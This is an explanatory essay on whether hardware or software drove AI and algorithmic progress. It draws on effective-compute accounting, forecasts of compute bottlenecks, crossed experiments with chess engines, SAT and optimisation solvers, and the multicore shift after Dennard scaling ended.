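# Chips or software: what hardware shocks and scaling experiments show about the sources of AI progress

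## What it means to ask whether chips or software drove progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly since the early 2010s. Over the same period, their developers bought more and faster chips, found methods that produce a better model from the same number of calculations, collected better data and hired more researchers. Because these changes happened together, a chart of progress over time cannot show which of them caused the improvement.

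### Compute, software and effective compute

Compute is the number of calculations a computer performs for a task. Researchers usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A developer can get ten times the compute by using chips that run ten times as fast, or by using ten times as many of the old chips.

Training compute is the compute used to produce one finished model. Research compute is used for experiments to find better methods, such as small trial runs of a new design. The finished model usually takes the smaller share. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the estimates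 were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data and unreleased models. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the actual calculations is probably somewhat lower than their share of spending.

Training compute can fall from one model to the next while the total compute used in development rises. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, but researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, think OpenAI probably used more compute to develop it when experiments are included.

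Software progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If reaching some test score took 100 units of compute two years ago and takes 25 today, software has become 4 times as efficient. "Software" includes training data as well as algorithms, since better data also reduces the compute needed. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho estimates that software is now becoming about 10 times as efficient each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times, and admits that his guess might change from day to day.

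Effective compute is the compute a developer uses, multiplied by the efficiency gained from software progress since some base year.

### Dividing the credit

Suppose that over some period hardware gives a developer 10 times as much compute, and better software makes each calculation count for 4 times as much. Effective compute then rises by a factor of 10 × 4 = 40.

Subtraction cannot split that rise between hardware and software, because the answer depends on which is added first. If software is added first, effective compute goes from 1 to 4. Hardware then raises it from 4 to 40 and seems to account for 36 of the 39 units gained, or 92%. If hardware is added first, it accounts for only 9 of the 39, or 23%. Logarithms remove the problem because they turn multiplication into addition. A tenfold rise is 3.32 doublings and a fourfold rise is 2, for a total of 5.32. Hardware therefore accounts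 for 3.32 / 5.32 = 62% of the doublings, whichever is added first.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did a calculation of this kind for programs that learn to predict text. They estimate that between 2014 and 2023 compute budgets grew about 1,000,000-fold and software gains were equivalent to a further 22,000-fold increase, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. They put the hardware share at slightly under two-thirds (the rounded factors give 58%). They warn against relying on this share, because the software figure extends an average rate over nine years and they did not directly observe a gain of that size in their data.

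Without better hardware, the developer would have kept the software's 38% and lost the hardware's 62% only under two further assumptions. The first is that the new software would work just as well on the old quantity of compute, and the second is that researchers could have found it without the extra machines.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show how much hangs on the assumption that software works equally well at any scale. Let *T* be training compute, *A* the efficiency of the algorithms and *C* the capability of the resulting model. The conventional formula is

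*C* = *A* × *T*.

Their alternative, which they offer as an extreme case, is

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of the two numbers. Better algorithms then help only as far as there is compute to exploit them. Put the example into both formulas, starting from *A* = 1 and *T* = 1. When *A* reaches 4 and *T* reaches 10, both give 40, and an observer who saw only what happened would report a 62% hardware share in either world. Now hold *T* at 1 and let *A* rise to 4 as before. The conventional formula gives 4, so software alone would have brought a fourfold gain. The alternative gives 1, which is no gain at all.

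Real software progress probably lies somewhere between these formulas. Some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that their benefit grows with the amount of compute used. Hans Gundlach and colleagues suggest in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that many measured software gains may result from growing compute.

The assumption about discovery could overstate or understate the progress a developer would have made on old machines. If researchers needed large experiments to find the fourfold improvement, that developer might have found only a twofold one. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have developed methods that suit large amounts of compute because compute was growing. With a fixed supply, they would have had reason to look for other methods, and they might have found some. As Ho notes in his essay for Epoch AI, we cannot tell from records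 of past models what would have happened if, for example, OpenAI had scaled up GPT-4 tenfold with the techniques of its day.

### Attribution, dependence and substitution

"Did chips or software drive progress?" therefore runs together three questions that can have quite different answers.

Attribution means working out how much of the past rise in effective compute came from doing more calculations and how much came from getting more out of each one. The 62% figure is an attribution of this kind.

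Dependence is about whether finding better software itself takes compute. Researchers test ideas by training models, and small tests can mislead them. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, on innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." If that happens often, a laboratory has to run big experiments to learn which ideas work, and a cut in research compute slows its software progress. Dependence doesn't determine attribution. Hardware could have 62% of the credit in a field where theorists found every software improvement with pencil and paper, and software could have nearly all the credit in a field where every improvement came from enormous experiments.

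The question of substitution is how far more or better research labour can make up for missing compute. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input replaces another. When it is below 1, the scarcer input becomes a bottleneck. A laboratory might depend heavily on experiments today because it has the machines, and many more researchers may or may not enable it to design smaller trials and stop the bad ones early. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), but Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu themselves, call the findings inconclusive.

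### Why forecasters need the answer

The share of past progress that came from chips does not determine what would happen if the supply of new chips stopped. In the example, if software progress does not depend on compute, the pace of progress (on the logarithmic scale) would fall by 62%, leaving the 38% that comes from software. If finding better software depends entirely on research compute, software progress would slow too, and the overall pace would fall towards zero as ideas got harder to find.

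In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) considered a milder case in which compute keeps growing, but more slowly. They looked at the "time horizon" of AI agents, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent completes with a given reliability. Their model treats research compute as the only limit on the search for better algorithms, so halving compute growth eventually halves growth in the time horizon. Using OpenAI's projection of its spending to 2030, they found that agents would manage month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay was 7 years. The dates extend a trend from 2019 to 2025 and are already becoming outdated, but the size of the delay comes largely from the assumption that only compute limits algorithmic progress, which they call contestable. When they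 add researchers to the model, the slowdown is as severe only if growth in research labour also slows.

The other forecast assumes that the number of chips stays fixed while the number of researchers grows. If AI systems become able to do AI research, a company could gain a vast research staff without buying new hardware. Sceptics, whose case Tom Davidson sets out in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), argue that machine learning depends on experiments, which take compute, and that each new idea needs more experiments than the last. Progress must therefore slow once researchers use their machines as well as they can. Estimates of substitution from other parts of the economy would cap software progress at between 2 and 100 times today's pace, however many researchers join. Davidson thinks those estimates overstate how scarce compute would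 be, partly because more efficient algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute could grow at least 100,000 times in under a year without more hardware.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that, for progress to accelerate with every outside input held fixed, a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index (a combined score across many AI tests) would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the increase in recent years was about 9%, based on a survey of engineers that they think exaggerates the benefit. They also treat software and training compute as interchangeable, as in *C* = *A* × *T*. If software gains only help when compute also grows, the required productivity increase is larger.

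### Learning from hardware shocks

An experiment inside a laboratory could test dependence and substitution directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute and measure how much each team achieves. They concede that this would be expensive, and one of their cheaper alternatives is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the compute, twice the researchers, or both.

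Short of that, researchers can look for accidents of history that did something similar. A natural experiment is an event outside the researcher's control that changes one cause for some people and not for others, as an experimenter would. According to Pischke (2021), the approach grew out of a movement in labour economics in the 1980s. David Card, Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens shared the 2021 Nobel economics prize for work on it. *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021), the Nobel Prize's official summary, mentions minimum wages and immigration among its subjects.

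Economists often analyse such events by difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an exposed group with the change in a less exposed group over the same period. In a hypothetical example, a fire at a chip factory leaves one group of laboratories with half the compute it expected and spares another group. Both groups improved their software by 30% a year before the fire. Afterwards, the exposed group improves by 18% a year and the spared group by 25%. The exposed group has slowed by 12 percentage points, but the spared group has also slowed by 5 for other reasons, so the estimated effect of the fire is the remaining 7 points. This estimate is correct only if both groups would have slowed by the same amount without the fire. Nobody can observe that, but it is more plausible if the groups' rates of improvement had risen and fallen together for years beforehand.

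A hardware shock is informative about AI progress when it meets four conditions.

1. It came as a surprise. Chip makers announce plans years ahead, and programmers who see a change coming prepare for it. Part of their response then falls before the event, where a comparison of before and after will miss it.

2. It hit some researchers more than others. If every laboratory loses the same share of its compute in the same month, only the comparison with earlier years remains, and everything else that happened around then gets mixed in. Ideas also travel. When spared laboratories publish their methods, exposed ones can copy them, and the gap between the groups understates what the lost compute cost.

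3. Researchers know its size. A slowdown of 7 points means one thing if laboratories lost half their compute and another if they lost a tenth. Spending figures are a poor substitute for counts of calculations, for the reason that Denain and Wu give about idle chips. Size also limits how far a result carries. Davidson complains in his Forethought note that economists often estimate substitution where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while forecasts of automated research stretch the result across several powers of ten.

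4. It did not change software by another route. The event should affect software only through the amount of compute that researchers have. A new kind of chip may suit some algorithms better than others, arrive with new programming tools, or draw students and investors into the field. Any of these could speed up software progress even if the number of calculations had stayed the same, and a difference-in-differences estimate would wrongly credit the gain to compute.

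## Running old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones

If an old program still runs, researchers can do a crossed experiment instead of waiting for an accident of history. They run both the old program and a new one on an old computer and a new computer. Comparing each program's results on the two machines shows how much faster hardware helps software of that era, and the gain can differ a good deal between the two programs.

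Most such tests come from chess, logic puzzles and industrial planning. Programmers in these fields have worked on the same well-defined tasks for decades, and anyone can check whether a program won the game or solved the problem.

### Christiano's two matches

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a convincing test that would split the progress of chess engines (programs that play chess) into three parts: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers.

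The third part is hard to attribute because programmers write for the machines of their day. An engine from 2020 might use a method that pays off only after it has examined millions of positions. On a machine that can examine only a few thousand, it might be no better than an engine from 1995. Anyone who compared the two engines on a modern machine would then credit software with a gain that also needed faster chips.

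Christiano proposed two matches.

1. Run the old engine on the hardware of its own time, and find out how little compute the new engine needs to beat it. This measures improvement at the task for which programmers designed the old engine.

2. Run the new engine on the hardware of its own time, and find out how much compute the old engine needs to compete with it. This measures the same improvement plus the new engine's adaptation to bigger machines.

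In his made-up example, the new engine wins the first match with 1% of the old hardware, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware to keep up in the second. Software has then become 100 times as efficient on the old hardware and 10,000 times as efficient on the new. The 100-fold difference between these figures is due to the software's adaptation to the hardware. Most published measures of software progress would fall between the two figures, depending on the machine used for the test.

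The two matches can also distinguish between the two formulas that Cunningham and colleagues compared. The fourfold software gain from the earlier example would appear in both matches under the conventional formula, but only on the new hardware under their alternative, where all of it would be adaptation.

Christiano noted that the first match understates progress if programmers have stopped trying to write good engines for small machines. So he wanted testers to pick whichever modern engine works best on a tiny computer and give it no more memory than the old machine had.

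### An old chess engine on a modern machine

hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, took up the question on the forum LessWrong. The first difficulty was finding an old engine that still worked. Both men favoured Fritz, a leading engine of the 1990s, but versions from before 2001 cannot communicate with the standard tool for running matches. hippke settled on Rebel 6, which its author, Ed Schröder, had converted.

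Elo points measure chess players' strength from their game results. A player with a 100-point lead can expect to score about 64% in a match, and one with a 400-point lead about 91%. In a first trial of 1,000 games, the modern engine Stockfish beat Rebel every time. That result shows that Rebel was weaker but not by how much, so hippke rented a server and played 1,911 games between Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13, with equal time and memory. Rebel drew 18 and won none, which puts it 941 Elo points behind, give or take 63.

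Stockfish 13 is rated about 3630 at that speed, which puts Rebel at about 2689 on the modern machine. Rebel was rated 2415 on a Pentium 90, a home-computer processor from 1994, so about 200 times as much compute added 274 points. The gap between Rebel on the old machine and Stockfish on the new one is 1215 points. Hardware accounts for 23% of it and software for 77%.

The 63-point margin alone would allow a hardware share anywhere from 17% to 28%. The two end points are also uncertain, because Elo ratings only compare players within one pool, and the 2415 comes from a Swedish rating list of December 1996. If ratings on that list run higher or lower than those in the source of Stockfish's 3630, the 274 points are off by the same amount.

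hippke also compared two versions of Stockfish, from 2013 and 2021. The older one, Stockfish 3, needed about 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13. A good desktop processor became only about 8 times as fast over those years, and giving Stockfish 3 that much extra compute raised it by 189 points. A rating list that includes many engines puts the two versions 379 points apart. The Stockfish team, which tests new versions against old ones, gets 631. Playing an engine against its own relatives evidently inflates the gap. hippke concludes that compute explains 50% of the progress on the first figure and 30% on the second.

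These percentages are probably too high. When the Stockfish team plays one version against another on the same machine, the result measures only the software gain. Adding the 189 points from hardware to the 631 from software gives 820, so the hardware share is 23%. If the rating list also compares engines at equal speed, its 50% falls to 33%. Counting in doublings of compute avoids the rating scale. Hardware supplied 3 doublings (a factor of 8) and software the equivalent of 5 (a factor of 32), so hardware's share is 3 out of 8, or 38%.

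Christiano asked for the reverse match in the comments. When Stockfish 3 examined 10 million positions per move, Stockfish 13 needed only 375,000 to match it, or roughly one-thirtieth as many. That is close to the factor of 32 found in the other direction, which would suggest that adaptation played little part over these eight years. But hippke played only ten games for this check, and the main comparison used games of 30 seconds or less. Christiano's design also requires running the machines of 2013 against those of 2021, which neither match did.

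### A modern chess engine on an old machine

The year before, hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) had taken the opposite approach and slowed a modern engine down. Stockfish 8 has a rating of about 3400 on modern hardware and still reaches about 3000 on hardware from 1997. That year, IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 purpose-built chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but IBM would not have needed a supercomputer if it had had the software of two decades later.

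hippke first estimated that Stockfish 8 would have equalled Kasparov on an ordinary PC of 1994. A more careful calibration in hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) moved the date to 1997, about nine years before PC engines of the day got there on the yearly rating lists.

For that second study, hippke made Stockfish 8 play against copies of itself with half the thinking time, halving the time twelve times in all. The first four halvings, from 17.5 million positions per move to 1.1 million, lowered its rating by a total of 97 Elo points. The last four, from about 68,000 positions to about 4,300, lowered it by 899. These results suggest that doubling compute can add 14 points or more than 300, depending on how much compute the engine already has, whereas chess players often assume it adds 70.

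By comparison, Rebel gained 274 points from roughly 200 times as much compute. Stockfish 8 loses between 325 and 500 points when its compute is cut 200-fold, which is between seven and eight halvings. The same hardware therefore seems to help the newer program more. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other.

When hardware and software interact, the share of progress attributed to each depends on which is upgraded first. Starting from Rebel on the Pentium 90, if the hardware is upgraded first, it accounts for 274 of the 1,215 points, or 23%. If the software is upgraded first, hardware accounts for whatever the new engine gains from the faster machine, which is between 27% and 41% of the total if Stockfish 13 loses as much from slow hardware as Stockfish 8 did. This range is rough because it relies on results from a different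 version and from matches of an engine against itself.

Taking logarithms does not solve this problem. It worked in the earlier example only because effective compute was a simple product of hardware and software. The crossed experiment has to test whether hardware and software also combine this way in real programs.

Compute's share also depends on the period. hippke put it at about 50% over 10 years and 22% over 25, and concluded that a fixed percentage is not a good answer. hippke's explanation is that an old engine gains less from each further doubling of compute, so a long run of hardware improvement adds little to it. Rebel gained about 36 points per doubling over nearly eight doublings, while Stockfish 3 gained 63 per doubling over three. This fits the explanation, although Rebel was also a different engine. The 50% and 22% figures also differ partly because only the Rebel calculation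 included the hardware gain in the total.

### Logic-puzzle solvers in all four combinations

Nobody ran Stockfish 13 on a Pentium 90, so the chess results leave one of the four combinations of old and new programs and computers to guesswork. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) tested all four combinations with SAT solvers.

A SAT solver takes a logical formula made of statements that can be true or false, and tries to find a combination that makes the formula true or prove that none exists. Engineers and mathematicians can turn many practical problems into this form. Fichte and colleagues took three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019. They ran each solver on 200 problems, on both a Pentium III computer from 1999 and a server from 2019, with a limit of 900 seconds per problem and the same cap on memory. The table shows how many problems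 at least one of the three solvers in each group solved on each computer.

| | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers of 1996–2003 | 87 | 124 |
| Solvers of 2016–2019 | 124 | 198 |

As a group, the old solvers on the new machine tied with the new solvers on the old machine. Individually, the new solvers solved an average of 94 problems, and the old ones 80. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. Researchers studying AI progress cite the result in much the same way. Ho and colleagues, for example, list it among studies that put algorithmic advances "on par with" hardware.

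Better hardware and better software together raised the total from 87 to 198 problems, a gain of 111. Each alone added 37, and the other 37 appear only when a solver has both. The tie therefore does not mean that each factor produced half of the progress. Hardware gets a third of the credit if it is upgraded first and two-thirds if it is upgraded last. With the averages for individual solvers, its share ranges from 20% to 70%.

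Some of this spread comes from measuring progress by the number of problems solved. Hardware multiplies the old solvers' total by 1.43 and the new solvers' total by 1.60, and its share of the gain on a logarithmic scale ranges only from 43% to 57%. But the number of problems solved has no natural link to compute, so there is no strong reason to prefer the logarithmic scale to the raw count, or the reverse. The new solvers on the new machine also solved close to the maximum of 200 problems, so a harder set might have shown a larger interaction.

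The results for individual solvers suggest that adaptation to hardware also affected performance. MapleSat19, which won the main SAT competition of 2019, solved 195 problems on the new machine, the most of any modern solver. On the old machine it solved the fewest of them, 77, while Glucose, which is three years older, solved 106. Fichte and colleagues suspect that MapleSat19's developers had tuned it to modern hardware, though they admit that they have no good explanation. Among the old solvers, Siege, from 2003, solved the fewest problems on the 1999 machine (37) but the most on the 2019 machine (93). Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 on the old machine and only 3 more on the new one.

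Solvers differ in the quality of their code as well as in their methods. To compare methods alone, Fichte and colleagues also tested programs by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had written several generations of algorithm in a uniform style. One uses the standard method of the early 1990s, which tries out values and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. Another uses the method that replaced it, which also learns a new rule from each contradiction. Moving from the old machine to the new one raised the newer method's score from 31 problems to 98, while the older method's score fell from 6 to 4. When Knuth's program for simplifying the formulas ran first, however, the older method did benefit, rising from 4 problems to 45.

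Fichte and colleagues chose problems that were neither trivial for modern solvers nor hopeless for old ones, drawing on competitions from 2009 and 2012. Developers of the newer solvers could have tuned their programs on such problems, but developers in 1996 could not. Some older solvers were also missing from the comparison. The source code of Siege seems to be lost, and BerkMin, a strong rival, no longer runs on modern systems. The table credits each generation with every problem that any of its solvers could solve, so a missing solver can only make its generation look weaker.

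### Linear and integer programming

Linear programming finds the best use of limited resources when the goal and the limits can all be written as weighted sums. A refinery might use it to find the most profitable mix of fuels, given its crude oil supplies and equipment capacity. Integer programming also requires some quantities to be whole numbers, as when a company decides whether to open a factory. Companies buy solvers for these problems, and successive commercial releases provide a long record of software progress.

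*A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) reports that between 1988 and 2004, algorithms for linear programming became about 3,300 times as fast on a given machine, while machines became about 1,600 times as fast. The combined speedup is more than 5 million times, and hardware accounts for 48% of the doublings in speed.

To measure progress in integer programming, Bixby, who helped create the solvers CPLEX and Gurobi, ran twelve releases of CPLEX from 1991 to 2007 on identical machines. He tested them on 1,892 problems, with a limit of 30,000 seconds per problem, and compared each release with the one before. Multiplying the average gains gave a total software speedup of more than 29,000 times. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes progress on a benchmark of this size as a doubling of speed every 13 months, and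 calls it the largest measured gain among the related fields it considers.

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) cites a very different result for the same first and last releases. Work by Andrea Lodi compared CPLEX 1.2 directly with CPLEX 11 on 1,734 problems and found an average speed-up by a factor of 68.

The time limit probably explains much of the gap between 68 and 29,000. If the new solver takes 10 seconds and the old one is stopped at the 30,000-second limit, a direct comparison gives a speed-up of 3,000, even if the old solver would have needed a century. Bixby compared each release with the next and multiplied the speed-ups. The total can be far higher than a direct comparison allows, because each step uses a new set of problems that at least one of the two releases can solve. The resulting 29,000 is a projection,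 as Bixby says, and not an average speed-up that anyone observed between the first release and the last.

Both tests used only modern machines, so they are closer to Christiano's second match than to his first. They cannot show how fast the 2007 release would have been on a 1991 computer. People still multiply such figures by the growth in hardware. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper, multiplies a software gain of 780,000 by a hardware gain of 570,000 to get a total of about 450 billion, which is right only if hardware and software do not interact.

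To measure how much new hardware speeds up old code, Koch and colleagues ran a part of CPLEX that had not changed in twenty years on a Pentium III and on a desktop processor from the late 2010s. The average time for 16 problems fell from 1,146 seconds to 56, a factor of about 20. The speedup on individual problems ranged from a factor of about 15 to more than 45, and it halved when they kept the modern processor's other cores busy. Old programs cannot use several cores at once, or more than 4 gigabytes of memory, unless someone rewrites them.

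They then compared solvers on the modern machine, taking the fastest solver from around 2000 to 2003 and the fastest from around 2020 for each problem. Software had become about 9 times as fast for linear programming and 50 times as fast for integer programming. Multiplied by the 20-fold hardware gain, these give total speedups of about 180 and 1,000 times. Hardware accounts for 58% of the doublings in speed for linear programming and 43% for integer programming.

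For integer programming, however, the factor of 50 covers only the 105 out of 339 problems that both generations could solve within 24 hours. The old solvers failed on 149 of the 240 problems in the most recent test collection, even with a day on the modern machine, or roughly twenty days on the Pentium III. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average to solve the same 149.

No single speed-up adequately measures progress on such problems. Koch and colleagues show that the result depends largely on the time limit and how failures are scored. Counting every failure as the full time limit gives a 37-fold software gain with a one-hour limit and a 335-fold gain with a 24-hour limit. A scoring rule that penalises failures heavily can raise the gain to 8,125-fold. They prefer to report two figures, the 50-fold speed-up on problems that both generations solve and the 62% of problems that only the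 new one can solve.

This is because an integer-programming solver splits a problem into smaller ones, for example by assuming first that the factory opens and then that it does not, and continues until it can rule out everything except the best answer. The number of cases can grow very quickly. A machine 20 times as fast gets through 20 times as many, but that may be a tiny fraction of the total, while a better algorithm can make most of them unnecessary. On one problem, an old solver worked through 28,354 cases in more than 32 hours on the Pentium III. A new solver on the modern machine solved the problem in under 3 seconds without splitting it.

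More compute would have fixed few of the old solvers' failures. Koch and colleagues found only 14 problems that took the old solvers between 2 and 24 hours, so running them twelve times as long added 14 solutions. On the hardest problems, no amount of hardware one could buy would make up for twenty years of software progress.

In linear programming, by contrast, the old solvers could handle every problem in the test that the new ones could, given enough time and memory. Memory was sometimes the obstacle. For one problem with 29 million variables, published in 2008, the methods that could solve it needed about 256 gigabytes, far more than most computers had. The first person to solve it, in 2009, had to keep much of the data on disk, and the calculation took 139 days. Within about ten years, a large server solved it in 16.5 hours.

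Hardware and software reinforced each other in the SAT test, but progress in one can also limit the gains from the other. Chip makers now add speed mainly by putting more cores on a chip, which lets a solver examine more cases in parallel. Integer-programming researchers have meanwhile concentrated on reducing the number of cases, and a problem with only one case left gets no further speed-up from parallel examination. Koch and colleagues observe that the two lines of development support each other less than they used to.

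Some hardware changes make a crossed experiment impossible. As of 2020, no leading solver used graphics chips, which suit dense tables of numbers better than the mostly empty ones in these problems. Programmers have since written linear-programming solvers for these chips, and *cuPDLPx* (2025) reports one that solved 382 of 383 test problems to moderate precision. A solver from 2001 would gain nothing from a graphics chip, and no graphics chip from 2001 could run the new one. Even with ordinary processors, Koch and colleagues found that twenty years was about the longest span they could compare. Their old programs failed on one of the newer systems, and no current versions of the solvers run on 32-bit computers.

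### Compute that went into the software

A crossed experiment leaves out the compute used to develop the new program. According to hippke, the Stockfish developers test changes by playing thousands of fast games. A programmer with a Pentium 90 could not have done that, and might never have learned which changes worked. Running a modern Stockfish on old hardware therefore shows how well the old machine could have played, but not whether anyone could have written the program at the time.

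The difficulty is greater when an engine has learned from data. Since version 12, Stockfish has judged positions with a small neural network that takes a lot of computing to train. Christiano wanted testers to leave out any knowledge that programmers in the old era lacked the resources to produce, because including it could greatly overstate what human programmers achieved. He had in mind a Stockfish from before version 12. hippke left out stored opening moves and endgame tables, which have a small effect, but played Rebel against Stockfish 13. Some unknown part of the 941-point software gap therefore came from training compute, so the 77% for software is too high as a measure of programmers' ingenuity.

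The imbalance is extreme in the board game Go. A commenter on Christiano's proposal pointed out that the neural-network program KataGo plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core with little searching ahead, while older programs cannot reach that level even on large computing clusters. The commenter attributes most of the improvement to hardware that made the networks practical, since the search methods are old. But in a crossed experiment, nearly all of the improvement would appear to come from software, because KataGo needs so little hardware once trained.

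Software can also advance without new machines, as it did in integer programming. The largest jump in Bixby's series, a speed-up of more than 10 times in 1998, came when the CPLEX developers built in ideas that mathematicians had published over the previous thirty years. Developers of commercial solvers had ignored nearly all of them. But Bixby also describes how hardware limited earlier methods. In the 1960s, one widely used computer had only tape storage, which forced programmers to follow each branch of the search to the bottom before they tried another. The larger machines of the 1970s let them try methods that would not have worked on earlier ones.

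Chess, SAT and integer programming may also be unrepresentative. Another commenter objected to Christiano that a field with a long, consistent record of performance is by definition one that no breakthrough has ever solved. Christiano was more hopeful in his reply to the commenter who had raised Go. He said that if research effort brought similar returns in a few different fields, that would be some evidence about neural networks too. To get more direct evidence, researchers have to train old and new neural-network designs from scratch at different scales, because an already trained network reflects the compute available when it was made.

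## The end of Dennard scaling, 2004 to 2007

Until the early 2000s, each new generation of processors ran existing programs faster without any changes to their code. Then heat prevented chip makers from making transistors switch much faster. They could still fit more transistors on a chip, so from 2005 they sold chips with two or more processors. Programs that could divide their work among several processors kept speeding up, while others gained little. The change is a possible natural experiment because the same new chips helped some users far more than others.

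### Dennard's rule and why it failed

In 1974, the engineer Robert Dennard worked out how a chip's power use changes as its transistors shrink. *Multicore Challenges*, an article for electronics engineers, gives his rule in round numbers. If transistors shrink to about 70% of their former length, twice as many fit on a chip and they run 40% faster, yet the whole chip uses no more power than before.

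The rule follows from a short calculation. A transistor is a tiny switch, and it has to move some electric charge each time it switches. Leaving out constants, the power it uses is

power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency,

where capacitance is the charge it holds per volt and frequency is how often it switches. Now divide the transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor, *k*. The capacitance falls by a factor of *k* and the square of the voltage by *k*², while the smaller transistor can switch *k* times as often. The power it uses changes by a factor of

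(1/*k*) × (1/*k*²) × *k* = 1/*k*².

The transistor's area also shrinks by a factor of *k*², so *k*² times as many transistors fit into each square millimetre. Each uses 1/*k*² of the power, so the heat from each square millimetre stays the same.

If the voltage stays fixed, its term drops out, leaving (1/*k*) × *k* = 1. Each transistor then uses as much power as its larger predecessor, and because *k*² times as many fit in the same area, the power per unit of area rises by a factor of *k*². At *k* = 1.4, it about doubles in one generation and is 7.5 times as high after three.

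The voltage stopped falling because transistors leak current even when they are switched off. A transistor switches on when the voltage passes a threshold, and to keep a low-voltage transistor fast, engineers have to lower the threshold too. Leakage grows roughly tenfold each time the threshold falls by a tenth of a volt. Early chips leaked so little that designers could ignore it. By the early 2000s, with tens of millions of transistors on a chip, cutting the voltage further could waste more power through leakage than it saved in switching.

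Neil Thompson's *Moore's Law goes Multicore* describes how Intel, which then had 86% of the processor market, ran into the problem. Intel launched the Pentium 4 in November 2000 at 1.4 gigahertz (GHz), or 1.4 billion clock cycles per second. In spring 2002 it demonstrated a 4 GHz chip and said it expected to reach 10 GHz. On 14 October 2004 it abandoned the 4 GHz version and announced it would concentrate on chips with two cores, each a complete processor that can run a program by itself. The first of these, the Pentium D, followed in May 2005.

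Intel also cancelled its Tejas design over its power consumption, according to *The MANYCORE Revolution*, an article in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's news archive. By 2006, a single core was nearly three times slower than it would have been on the earlier trend. Clock speeds have risen little since. PC Gamer's *Life after Moore's Law* describes a four-core Intel chip from 2020 that runs at 3.6 GHz, about the same speed as a comparable chip from 2012.

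Several slower cores can do more work than one fast core for the same power. Suppose the voltage has to rise in step with the frequency, so that power grows with the cube of the frequency. A core running at 80% of full speed then uses 0.8³, or 51%, of full power. Two such cores use about as much power as one at full speed, but can do up to 1.6 times as much work. How close a program gets to that limit depends on how it was written.

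### How much a program gains from extra cores

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the most that a program can gain. Let *p* be the share of its running time on one core that it can split among several, and *n* the number of cores. The split part takes *p*/*n* of the original time, and the rest takes as long as before, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*).

A program that can split half its work across cores runs 1 / (0.5 + 0.125) = 1.6 times as fast on four cores as on one. A program that can split 95% runs 1 / (0.05 + 0.2375), or about 3.5, times as fast. Even with unlimited cores, the first program could run at most twice as fast and the second at most 20 times as fast. A clock running four times as fast would have sped both up about fourfold, if memory had sped up as much.

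The gain from extra cores varied widely even within Stata, a statistics program popular among economists. Thompson reports that after Stata's developers rewrote it for several cores, the median command ran 2.7 times as fast on eight cores as on one. Logistic regression, which breaks into nearly independent pieces, ran 6.5 times as fast, while a time-series method in which each step depends on earlier ones ran only 1.2 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, these speedups correspond to splitting about 72%, 97% and 19% of the work across the cores, respectively.

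If we count only the calculations a chip can perform, both programs in the four-core example received four times as much compute. Fichte and colleagues found the same kind of interaction between old and new logic solvers, but here it appears between programs of the same age.

### Thompson's study of Swedish firms

Before 2005, a new chip sped up every company's software. Afterwards it mainly helped companies whose software could use more than one core. Thompson used this change to estimate what better chips are worth to the companies that use them. If computing speed raises productivity, companies with multi-core software should have become more productive relative to the others from 2005 onwards, but not before.

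His detailed figures come from a draft he marked as preliminary and not for citation, so they deserve less weight than finished results. The summary of a later version, *The Economic Impact of Moore's Law* (2023), reports without figures that firms whose software was poorly suited to the new chips benefited much less from later hardware improvements.

The study follows Swedish firms from 2001 to 2007. A market research company had phoned 6,600 business sites to ask what software they used, and Thompson matched the answers to the firms' accounts. Because the accounts had gaps, he could use about 35% of the sample in the full analysis.

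He surveyed about 300 computer scientists at three American universities and in industry to find out how well each kind of software could use several cores. About a fifth replied. They rated categories such as databases, spreadsheets and web browsers on a seven-point scale from "not at all" to "completely" parallelised. Respondents rated accounting and antivirus programs as more parallel than browsers and compilers (which translate programmers' code into machine instructions). Each site's score was the plain average of the ratings for the software it used.

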